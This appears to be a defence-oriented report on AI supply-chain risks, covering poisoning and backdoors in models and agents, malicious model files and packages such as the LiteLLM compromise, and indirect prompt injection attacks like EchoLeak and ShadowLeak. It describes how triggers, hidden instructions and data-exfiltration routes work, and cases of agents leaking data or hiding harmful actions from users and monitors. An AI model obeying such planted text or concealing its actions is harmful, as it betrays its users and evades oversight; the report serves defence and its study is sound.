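The poisoned documents made up a tiny share of the training data. They averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion in all, so its poisoned share was 0.00016 per cent, or roughly one token in 620,000. The smallest model was trained on about 12 billion tokens, so its share was 0.0035 per cent. The largest model's share was more than 20 times smaller, but this did not protect it.

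This is good evidence that a bigger dataset does not dilute the effect of poisoned documents, but much weaker evidence that somebody could corrupt a model on GenAI.mil. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also thinks attackers would find it harder to get pages into the collected data than to write enough of them. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that vendors use to turn a model into a useful assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and the backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

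Defence contractors should pay more attention to the tests on fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and with Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A contractor's dataset usually comes from far fewer people than the open web does, so an attacker has fewer ways to tamper with it, but one dishonest or compromised labeller could supply all the poisoned examples needed.

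These results cast doubt on one remedy in the earlier NSA guidance, which was to add enough clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples and make the model forget them. Training on clean data after the poisoning may help, but mixing more clean data in with the poisoned samples does not appear to.

A model with a backdoor passes the victim's tests because they don't include the trigger. The NSA advises operators to treat a sudden change in performance as a possible attack and a gradual one as ordinary ageing of the data. That rule helps against crude poisoning, but a backdoor doesn't change performance until somebody uses it. Testers might find it by trying the trigger, or by training several models on different parts of the data and looking for one whose outputs differ from the rest.

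### Backdoors in agents

A poisoned agent can do more damage than a poisoned chat assistant because it can act. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on recordings of other agents at work. They then gave the models retail customer service and website navigation tasks. When a trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to send private information to the attacker's server and carry on with its job.

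In the simplest version, the attacker supplies some of the recordings. The researchers added poisoned recordings to a set of 4,000 clean retail ones. Adding 40 had no effect and adding 80 caused leaks in 1 per cent of tasks, but adding 100 caused leaks in 97 per cent. A developer who removes a quarter of the poisoned recordings might therefore stop the attack almost completely, or hardly affect it if the attacker planted many more than needed.

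Another version of the attack needs no access to the recordings. Developers often save money by letting a strong "teacher" agent explore websites and training a cheaper "student" on what the teacher did. The researchers hid instructions in web pages and software tools that the teacher used. The teacher obeyed them, and the student learned to do the same. When the trained student met the same instructions, it leaked data in every retail task, up from 17 per cent before training, and in 92 per cent of web tasks, up from 41 per cent.

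A developer would probably have been pleased with the retail agent, which completed 44 per cent of its tasks after training on the poisoned recordings, compared with 23 per cent before. Screening the data gave little protection. When the attacker had supplied the recordings, none of the four commercial and open safety models tested caught more than 8 per cent of the poisoned ones. One of the four caught 69 per cent of the web recordings with hidden instructions but missed 372, more than the 225 that the researchers had found were enough for a web backdoor to start working.

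The experiments also show that a backdoor's success depends on its trigger and its hidden action. A trigger made of natural words worked in 98 per cent of web tasks, but a random string of similar length worked in only 8 per cent at the same dose of poisoned data. When the hidden action was to visit the attacker's website instead of leaking data, the agent did so in 69 per cent of tasks but completed only 5 per cent of its real ones, which most users would notice. The hidden action therefore has to fit the agent's normal work, as sending an extra copy would for a military agent that files reports.

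These were small models run on public test tasks, and none completed much more than half of them. However, the backdoor worked more often in the larger models, in 47 per cent of retail tasks at 3 billion parameters and over 99 per cent at 7, 14 and 32 billion.

### Altered weights

An attacker who can change the finished model does not need to touch its training data. He may be an intruder or employee with write access to the weights, whether the vendor, a cloud company or the agency stores them. He may also publish his own model and wait for others to build on it. Either way, he trains a copy to contain the backdoor. The victim receives a file of the expected size, and the model answers normally.

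Comparing hashes exposes a swapped vendor file, but if the publisher is the attacker, there is no honest original to compare it with.

Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, showed that planted backdoors could survive safety training. Boisvert and colleagues later took models that they had heavily poisoned and fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. The backdoors still worked in more than 90 per cent of airline customer-service tasks and in all web tasks. The models at first became better at their tasks but kept the hidden behaviour, because nothing in the clean examples trained them out of it.

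The same team tried a detector called Watch the Weights, which Zhong and Raghunathan published in 2025. It compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions in which they changed, and raises an alarm when the model's internal activity follows those directions unusually closely. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97 per cent of harmless airline tasks and every harmless web task.

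If one task in 100 contained the trigger, then out of 10,000 tasks the detector would flag all 100 real cases and 9,603 harmless ones. An investigator would find one real case for every 97 alarms, which is only slightly better than the one in 100 found by checking tasks at random. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the detector's training examples of normal work, which differed from the tasks it then had to judge. An agency with good records of its own work might get better results, but it would need those records before it had any reason to suspect the model.

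### Files and packages that run code

To share a model, a developer has to pack it into a file, a process called serialisation. Some file formats can hold commands as well as numbers, including pickle, which has long been a common choice in the programming language Python. An attacker who adds a command to such a file needs only a place to publish it. When a victim loads the model, the command runs with the victim's permissions before anyone has asked the model a question, and the model may still work perfectly afterwards.

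The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) led guidance on this and other supply-chain risks, published in March 2026 with the NSA and agencies in Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, recommends formats that hold only weights and cannot run code, and notes that they rarely have significant drawbacks. Switching to one is among the easiest defences to adopt, but it does not protect against backdoors, which are in the weights themselves.

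Scanners can find many malicious files, but according to the guidance, some have continued to appear on popular sharing sites without triggering security checks. Attackers can also scatter pieces of malware among a model's weights, where antivirus software may not look, and use another program to reassemble them.

The text files around a model deserve as much suspicion as its weights. A deployed tool normally has a wrapper script, which builds the prompt and tidies up the answer, and a settings file. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, changed the answers of fifteen deployed models by altering only these two files, an attack that an agency would miss if it checked only the weights. The wrapper contained a hidden marker and acted only if the marker matched coded values in the settings, so neither file looked clearly malicious when examined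 alone. The attack also needs a secret key on the victim's machine, which makes it a more realistic threat from a contractor's employee who sets up the system than from a stranger who uploads a file.

#### The LiteLLM compromise

The software that connects a tool to its models is an attractive target because it holds passwords. LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program send requests to models from many vendors through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public store from which Python programmers install packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), initial evidence suggested that the attackers had bypassed the project's official release process and uploaded the files directly.

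The code searched each machine for login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) notes that installing version 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the code. In version 1.82.7, a program had to load the package first. *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the malware also opened a lasting back door into the machine and had tools for spreading through a company's cloud systems.

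Paganini also reported that the attackers had probably got in through a breach involving Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. A scanner needs wide access, so a project that adds one has to trust another supplier.

The malicious versions of LiteLLM went up at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI blocked them at 13:38, according to an alert from NHS Digital (2026). LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month, or an average of about 390,000 every three hours. The number of victims was probably far smaller, since many of those downloads are automated requests for a specific older version.

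An agency that waited a few days before installing any new release would not have received either version, though staff would still need a faster route for urgent security fixes. A classified network without an internet connection would have stopped the stolen passwords from leaving, but it would not have protected the contractor's developers, who build the tool on connected computers and may hold the keys to its source code.

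### What a valid signature proves

To sign a file, its publisher calculates a hash of the contents and uses a secret key to turn that hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the publisher signed this exact file.

Suppose a contractor is building the ship-counting model for the analyst's assistant. A labeller paid by a foreign service marks 200 pictures of submarines as barges, all of them showing a certain yellow buoy. The contractor trains the model on these pictures, so it miscounts submarines, and then signs the file. When the agency checks the file, the hash matches and the signature is valid, because nobody has changed the file since the contractor signed it. The check would have failed if someone had changed even a single number during delivery, but it can't detect sabotage that took place before the signing.

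The 2026 guidance from NCSC-NZ and its partners notes that hashes and signatures do not cover changes made before publication. To track earlier changes, the NSA recommends a provenance record, a signed ledger of where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards. Staff can add entries but cannot alter old ones, and whoever revises the data signs the revision. In the example, the ledger would show who labelled the 200 pictures but not that the labels were wrong. It is therefore mainly useful once somebody becomes suspicious, when investigators can use it to find everything else that the labeller touched and every model trained on it.

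Hashes work best when recorded early. If the curator of a picture list records a hash for each picture, a developer can discard any picture that has changed since, which defeats split-view poisoning. The hash doesn't catch a picture that was already malicious when the curator first saw it. For text gathered from across the web, the NSA suggests trusting only what appears on many separate sites. That makes poisoning harder, but it suits intelligence work poorly, because a valuable report may have only one source.

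The NSA also tells buyers to consider demanding a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromised data, a vendor can sign it honestly after checking very little, and the agency admits that filtering web-scale data remains "a best-effort endeavor". A buyer learns more by asking how the vendor filtered its data and what the filters caught when testers deliberately planted poisoned data.

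A software bill of materials lists the packages inside a product, and an AI version adds the models and the sources of their training data. On the day of the LiteLLM compromise, a security officer with an accurate list could have searched it for the two compromised versions and known within minutes which tools to disconnect, instead of having to ask every contractor. The list does not help find a bad component that nobody has discovered yet, and it goes out of date with each release unless a program updates it.

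The NSA had already advised scanning model files in isolation, and the 2026 guidance calls for the same treatment of outside data. It makes sense to test new software packages this way too. The test machine should have no real passwords and no internet access, and staff should record every connection the software attempts. LiteLLM's malicious code would have found nothing worth stealing on such a machine, and its attempt to contact an unfamiliar address would have stood out in the log. This test would not have revealed a backdoor in a model's weights.

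The guidance also suggests fine-tuning a model or pruning parts of it before use, to disrupt anything hidden inside. This may well break up malware stored among the weights, but it often makes the model perform worse. The experiments by Boisvert and colleagues are a reason not to count on fine-tuning to remove backdoors. Another suggestion is to train several models on different data and compare them, which could expose poisoning that affects only one. The guidance acknowledges that the expense may not be practical for lower-risk systems, but it is reasonable for a model that helps to choose targets.

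### Excluding models by origin

Because testing cannot show that a model has not been corrupted, Congress has excluded some models based on who made them. Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law on defence policy, requires the Pentagon to keep certain AI off its systems and remove any already there. The law names the Chinese developer DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it, and also covers other developers with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It also restricts contractors' use of such models on Pentagon work and allows waivers.

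The case for the ban is that the Pentagon currently cannot reliably find a backdoor in a model or train it away. If it could do either, it would be able to accept models from anyone and test them. A developer has better opportunities to plant a backdoor than any outsider, because it controls the data, the training and the final file. Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, so even a developer with no hostile intentions could be ordered to help. Under a ban, the Pentagon does not have to prove sabotage in each case.

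Critics can reply that origin is a poor guide to what a model contains. A foreign intelligence service that poisons public web pages reaches American developers as easily as Chinese ones. In the agent experiments, researchers put backdoors into both Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, so anyone who retrains and redistributes a model matters as much as its original developer. Choosing a well-known package from its proper source did not protect LiteLLM's users. The ban also treats different risks alike. A chat app that sends questions to servers in China can expose them immediately, whereas a model downloaded to an isolated network cannot send data out, although it could still contain a backdoor.

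The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) recommends that organisations "Know Your Supplier", which covers ownership along with other supply-chain risks. The ban is still a sensible minimum for classified and targeting systems, because the agency gives up little by avoiding a developer that a hostile state can command. The danger is that officials treat an American name as evidence that a model is uncompromised and relax the other checks.

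The ban will also be harder to enforce than the text of the law suggests. Developers can download an open model, retrain it and release it under a new name, and another company may build that version into a product for the Pentagon. It is less clear how far a rule about developers applies in such a case, and Pentagon officials may never learn where the weights originally came from unless the contractor's inventory lists the model's earlier versions.

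## Hostile instructions hidden in what the tool reads

Even if an agency has checked a model's maker, files and training data, a document that arrives after installation can mislead the model through prompt injection. Researchers call the attack indirect when the attacker, without using the tool, puts instructions in an email, web page or file that the tool will read later. Opponents of a military agency seldom have accounts on its assistant, but they can easily write something the agency will collect.

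### Why a model confuses evidence with orders

When an analyst asks a question, the software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved documents into one text. The model splits this text into tokens and generates its answer one token at a time, calculating at each step how strongly every earlier token should count. As Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) point out in *Cybersecurity AI*, those weights depend on what the tokens represent and not on who wrote them. Developers can label the documents as untrusted, but the labels are only more tokens. Training teaches a model to favour the developer's instructions over anything in a document, so a planted instruction is less likely to work, but it still can.

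Many security staff compare this with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. The attacker types part of a command into a web form that expects a name, and the database runs it. Programmers solved the problem with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and supply the visitor's text separately, so the database never reads that text as a command.

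In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning against the comparison, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The paper argues that language models have no separate channel for data, so they have no equivalent of a parameterised query. It calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with wide powers that someone with fewer powers tricks into using on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary one, but David C thinks that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and limit the damage. He adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

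Hidden instructions are a bigger problem for intelligence work than for most office work. A company can throw away a suspicious email and lose little, but for an agency that collects its adversaries' messages, a suspicious document may be the one most worth reading. Intercepted military messages are also full of genuine orders meant for other people. A filter that looks for commands would flag many of the best reports, and a model trained to ignore commands might leave those orders out of its summary.

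### One document, followed through

Suppose the analyst who watches the foreign naval base asks her AI assistant to summarise fifty documents collected this week. A foreign intelligence service wrote one of them, a dull maintenance report, to plant a paragraph of instructions for any AI that reads it. The instructions might be to reveal one of the agency's own secrets or to change the assessment.

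| Step | Control that would break it | Where the control falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The service plants the report and the agency collects it. | Collectors record each document's origin, and the software treats outside material as untrusted. | Almost everything an intelligence agency collects is untrusted. |
| Retrieval passes the report to the model, including text that a person would not see on the page. | A converter keeps only the visible text. | The paragraph may be in plain view on page 40. |
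| The model treats the paragraph as an instruction. | Training and input filters make this less likely. | Some attempts still succeed. |
| The model opens one of the agency's own secret reports. | The account that reads foreign documents cannot open other collections. | The analyst's question may itself be secret, and the model already has it. |
| The secret leaves in a message or web request. | The network blocks outgoing traffic, or ordinary software allows only fixed addresses. | A service at an approved address may pass the data on. |
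| Or the summary describes an unusual week as routine. | The analyst checks the summary against the originals. | Checking takes the time that the tool was supposed to save. |

An attacker can steal data this way only if the tool has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison has called this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one prevents the theft, but an intelligence tool has to read untrusted text and is much less useful without the agency's own reports, so the best option is usually to block the outgoing route. This is difficult because a picture that loads from the web can carry data out, just as an email can.

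### Theft with a single email

The best-documented example is EchoLeak, an attack that the security company Aim Security built in January 2025 against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how it worked. The attacker sent an employee one email, which she didn't have to open. When she later asked Copilot an ordinary question about her work, it could retrieve the email along with internal files. The model then followed the email's instructions and wrote sensitive details into the web address of a picture. When her computer tried to load the picture, the request sent those details to the attacker.

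Microsoft had set up three barriers. A classifier checked incoming text for injections, but this email read like a normal business request. Another program removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not recognise every way of writing one. The app also loaded pictures only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request. The last two barriers were ordinary software, so moving a check out of the AI helps only if programmers block every way around it.

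Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published it, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from a working commercial product, though the researchers who found the flaw are the only people known to have extracted data with it. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

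The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. The attacker hid text in an email instructing the agent to find sensitive messages and send them to the attacker's web address. The attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. The request left from the service's servers, so a victim's employer could not detect it by monitoring its own computers. An agency that rents an assistant in a vendor's cloud would need the vendor's logs to notice such a theft.

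### When nothing can leave the network

SIPRNet and JWICS are isolated from the internet, so an image hosted on an attacker's server would not load. A planted instruction could still expose a secret to unauthorised readers on the same network, or put it in a summary that goes to an ally. But false analysis is the greater danger on an isolated network, because the attack works if the analyst believes the summary, even if no data leaves the network.

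Public evidence on these attacks comes from office tasks, not intelligence work. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tested two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code, running on models from 2025. When the material they read contained hostile instructions, the agents adopted a decision chosen by the attacker in 59 to 76 per cent of eligible trials, depending on the combination of agent and model. In 56 per cent of eligible trials, on average, the agent adopted the decision, finished the job and left a record of its steps with nothing odd in it, so a supervisor who looked only for crashes or strange behaviour would have approved the work.

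A large public competition also measured how well attacks stay hidden. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted message tells the assistant to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A foreign intelligence service would want something very close to this from an analyst's assistant. In most scenarios, the organisers counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its answer to the user gave no sign of it. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its answer passed the organisers' tests for concealment about 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 24 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

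In *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point described a real case to the French site Clubic. A company was using AI agents to search its security logs for signs of attack. Intruders put an instruction in a free-text field of their web requests, and the agent that read it stopped recording their activity. They later told it to resume. Merveille's employer sells security products, and outsiders can't check his account because he did not name the company. But attackers can write much of the text in a security log, as they can in a collection of intercepts.

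Isolation does hamper an attacker by preventing him from seeing whether the tool followed his instruction. David C advises logging failed software calls, since an attacker usually has to refine his text through trial and error. Against an isolated network, he would refine it on a public model instead. Dziemian and colleagues found that this can work. They tried the 44 attacks in their test collection that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on other models, and 44 to 81 per cent succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. A foreign service would therefore practise on the most resistant model it can rent and hope that the agency uses that model or a weaker one.

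### How often the attack works

In January 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, showed how much the measured success rate of hidden instructions depends on the tester's effort. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks to develop them and others to test them. The best new attack worked 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although they had not been designed for them. The model is long out of date, but a low success rate for old attacks is still weak evidence that new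 ones will fail.

Hidden instructions are a risk for military cyber teams because their security tools routinely connect to hostile computers. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tested CAI, an AI agent that examines servers for weaknesses. They set up servers whose replies contained instructions to the agent, and 128 of 140 attacks succeeded, in about 20 seconds on average. A successful attack could give the server's owner control of the machine running the agent. After the researchers added their own safeguards, none of 140 attacks succeeded.

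Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI and so has a commercial interest in showing that the fix is complete. The authors also tested the safeguards on the same kinds of attack they had built them to stop. The 128 successful attacks are easier to believe than the zero reported after the fix, because a company gains little by exaggerating how badly its own product failed.

The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates ran from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that participants found at least one successful attack on every model. Attacks succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and against Opus in 13. More capable models weren't reliably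 safer. The correlation between scores on a hard science exam and attack success was weak and could easily have been due to chance.

These percentages don't measure the chance that a single hostile document will fool an agency's tool. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to aim for, so they knew more than a foreign service would. But the total also includes beginners' clumsy attempts, and each attack had only one turn to work.

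Results from 2026 show improvement, but only in some models. Gray Swan, which ran the competition, also maintains a benchmark, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the benchmark results published with Claude Opus 5 in July. Attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0 per cent of cases against Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that Gray Swan opened a public tracker late in the year, which included Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 2.3 per cent and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 94.3 per cent. Nemotron is an open model that anyone can download. Open models are the easiest to install on an isolated network, but they were generally more vulnerable on the tracker.

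Vendors' own test results need more caution. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic recorded no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample, that result is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. OpenAI gave an average of 3.77 per cent for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that this is not the probability of a real breach. Nobody can rank the two models from these figures, because each company chose its own tasks and attackers.

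A model's resistance to hidden instructions also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment, but that a single attempt worked 17.8 per cent of the time when the model operated a graphical screen without extra safeguards. An agency should therefore test the whole tool at the job it will do, since a model's score in another setting may greatly overstate its resistance.

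### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker who can plant one document can usually plant a hundred. If each attempt independently has probability p of working, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where (1 − p)^k is the chance that they all fail. With p = 1 per cent, the attacker has an even chance of success after 69 attempts and about a 63 per cent chance after 100. At 0.2 per cent, the rate for a single attempt on Opus 5, a hundred attempts would give an 18 per cent chance and a thousand would give 86 per cent.

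Attempts are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the next one's chance of success. This is rarely exactly true, and some published tests make it possible to check. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and other sources allow similar comparisons.

| Model and test | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Testers measured | Source |
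|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five harmful tasks | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical screen, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
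| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |

The formula overestimates every time, and the error grows with the number of attempts. A likely reason is that the tests mix easy targets with hard ones. If a third of the scenarios resist every attempt, the overall success rate can't exceed two-thirds, however many attempts are made. Likewise, if a foreign service sends one agency a hundred copies of the same paragraph and the first ten fail, the other ninety probably will too.

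An attacker who varies his text and learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts. The formula is best used as a warning that a small chance of success on one attempt is weak evidence of safety over a year. It also shows that the number of documents matters, because an assistant that reads thousands of foreign documents a day gives an opponent thousands of chances.

### Training and filters

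Vendors train their models on examples of injections, which probably accounts for much of the improvement since 2024, but more examples don't always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two programs that generate attacks. One produced 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other 4,282. Researchers retrained the model separately on each set, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks where it was known to be weak. At worst, attackers hijacked the model trained on the larger set in 19 tasks and the other in 11. The larger set gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons. The researchers think it contained many rewordings of the same few tricks.

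*PIPETTE* (2026) presents a training method that rewards the attacking program for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether it serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text around 250 times still got through on up to 10 per cent of the 40 weak tasks. The models tested were small. An agency that buys a closed model can't retrain it this way and has to wait for the vendor's next version.

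Input filters are easier to add, because they read the documents before the main model does. But, as *PIPETTE* explains, the agent must ignore the planted text and still use the genuine information around it. A filter called PromptGuard, which discards any document it flags, blocked slightly more of one type of attack than PIPETTE did, but the agent using it completed only 16 per cent of its users' tasks during those attacks, Help Net Security reports. An opponent could exploit such a filter by putting an obvious injection into a true document to keep an intelligence analyst from reading it. Flagged documents should therefore go to a person for review instead of being discarded.

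Filters also do worse against attackers who study them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against injections and related attacks. Most were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to each defence beat all 12, with success rates above 90 per cent against most of them. David C is especially sceptical of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording, and he warns buyers against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

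Filters can still help. When Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment, its improved safeguards cut the share of successful attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent. The result for Opus 4.6 on a graphical screen was much less reassuring, as safeguards lowered the chance of a breach within 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent. An agency can reasonably use a filter to reduce the number of attacks that reach the model, but should not give the tool wider access because it has a filter.

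Checks on a tool's output can be more reliable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences by an AI attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it, which let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. However, the testers had planted those secrets, so the code could be written to search for them. Such code cannot recognise a false statement such as "a routine week".

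### Designs that keep documents from choosing actions

David C puts more trust in limits that ordinary software enforces whatever the model does. He likes a rule of thumb from an online discussion that when a model reads something from an outside party, its permissions should drop to what that party would have. Under this rule, a model that has read a foreign service's email should have no more access to the agency's accounts than the foreign service does.

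He cites one of the first major designs of this kind, CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. It divides the work between two models. Suppose the analyst asks for a summary of the week's reports to be sent to her commander. One model receives only her request and writes a short program that finds the reports, has them summarised and sends the result to the commander. The other model reads the reports but can't use any software, and can only return text to fill a gap in the program. Ordinary code then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against fixed rules, such as one against sending secret text to an outside address. A planted instruction can't add a step, because the program was written before any model read the reports.

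CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks with these protections, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system. CaMeL typically used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Microsoft has developed FIDES, a design with a similar purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

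The loss of seven percentage points is acceptable for a tool that can send messages or change records. CaMeL works best for routine tasks, because the user knows the steps in advance. Intelligence research is often less predictable, as when an analyst reads a name in one report and decides to look it up in another collection. If the tool may do the same on its own, the document's content again influences its next action. An agency can have the analyst approve each new search, though she will approve them carelessly if there are too many.

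CaMeL also does little against false analysis. The program sends the right summary to the right commander, but the model that wrote the summary has read the hostile paragraph and may have left out the submarines. To limit this, the tool can process each of the fifty documents in a separate session, so that the planted paragraph cannot affect how the model reads the other forty-nine. If each session returns only fixed fields, such as a date, a place and a number of ships, an instruction cannot reach the model that combines the results. These fields lose the nuance of the full text, so the analyst should be able to open the passage behind each entry. The foreign service can still falsify the entry for its own document, but it could do the same by writing a false report, and analysts already compare reports with one another.

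## AI agents that hold credentials and act on networks

A hostile document can mislead a chat assistant into giving a wrong answer, but somebody still has to act on that answer. An agent can act on its own because it holds credentials, which are the passwords, keys and digital tokens that make other computers accept its requests. The damage a misled agent can do depends largely on what its credentials allow.

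### How an agent acts

Suppose the assistant that watches the foreign naval base prints the wrong date on its daily summary, and a developer tells a coding agent to fix the fault. The agent's model receives this goal and a list of software tools, such as one for opening files and one for running tests. To open a file, the model has to write a short request that names the tool and gives the details. The program around the model carries out the request, attaching a credential so that the computer holding the file will accept it. The program then adds the file's contents to the model's input, and the model chooses the next step. After perhaps thirty rounds of reading, editing and testing, the model reports that the job is done.

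The computer that holds the file checks only the credential. The check doesn't show whether the request came from the developer's goal, a mistake by the model, or a sentence somebody planted in a file the model read five steps earlier.

### The Model Context Protocol

Most developers now connect agents to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot have all adopted it, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. The owner of a database or an email system sets up an MCP server, a program that offers the system's functions in a standard form. When the agent requests a list of the server's software tools, it receives each tool's name and a plain-language description. The model picks a tool based on the descriptions, the agent sends the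 request, and the server runs the tool and returns the result.

The NSA's May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, warns that adoption of the protocol has outpaced security, mainly because the standard leaves most protections to whoever builds each server. For example, logging in is optional, and many servers don't require it. Those that do often fail to distinguish a user who may read records from one who may delete them. The credentials are usually bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, and the core standard doesn't require them to expire.

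A user gave the server that connects to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, blanket access to act on his behalf. With such loose permissions, a malicious software tool could read his private code and publish it in a public folder.

A server's owner can also change what the server does after a user has approved it, without asking for approval again. Researchers demonstrated this by connecting an agent to two servers, one for WhatsApp and one of their own. Their server showed a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The new description led the agent to hand over the user's WhatsApp messages.

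Other weaknesses arise from what passes between the parts. A message can carry program code as well as data, and attackers have run commands on servers by hiding them in ordinary requests. Two software tools from different sources can share a name, so the agent may load an attacker's tool instead of the intended one. Servers may interpret the same message differently. An attacker can also overload a server with complex but legitimate tasks. Many servers keep too few records for anyone to work out afterwards what happened. Problems can also begin without an attacker, as when a developer sets up an unprotected server for weather reports and a colleague later uses it to look up the locations of people or equipment.

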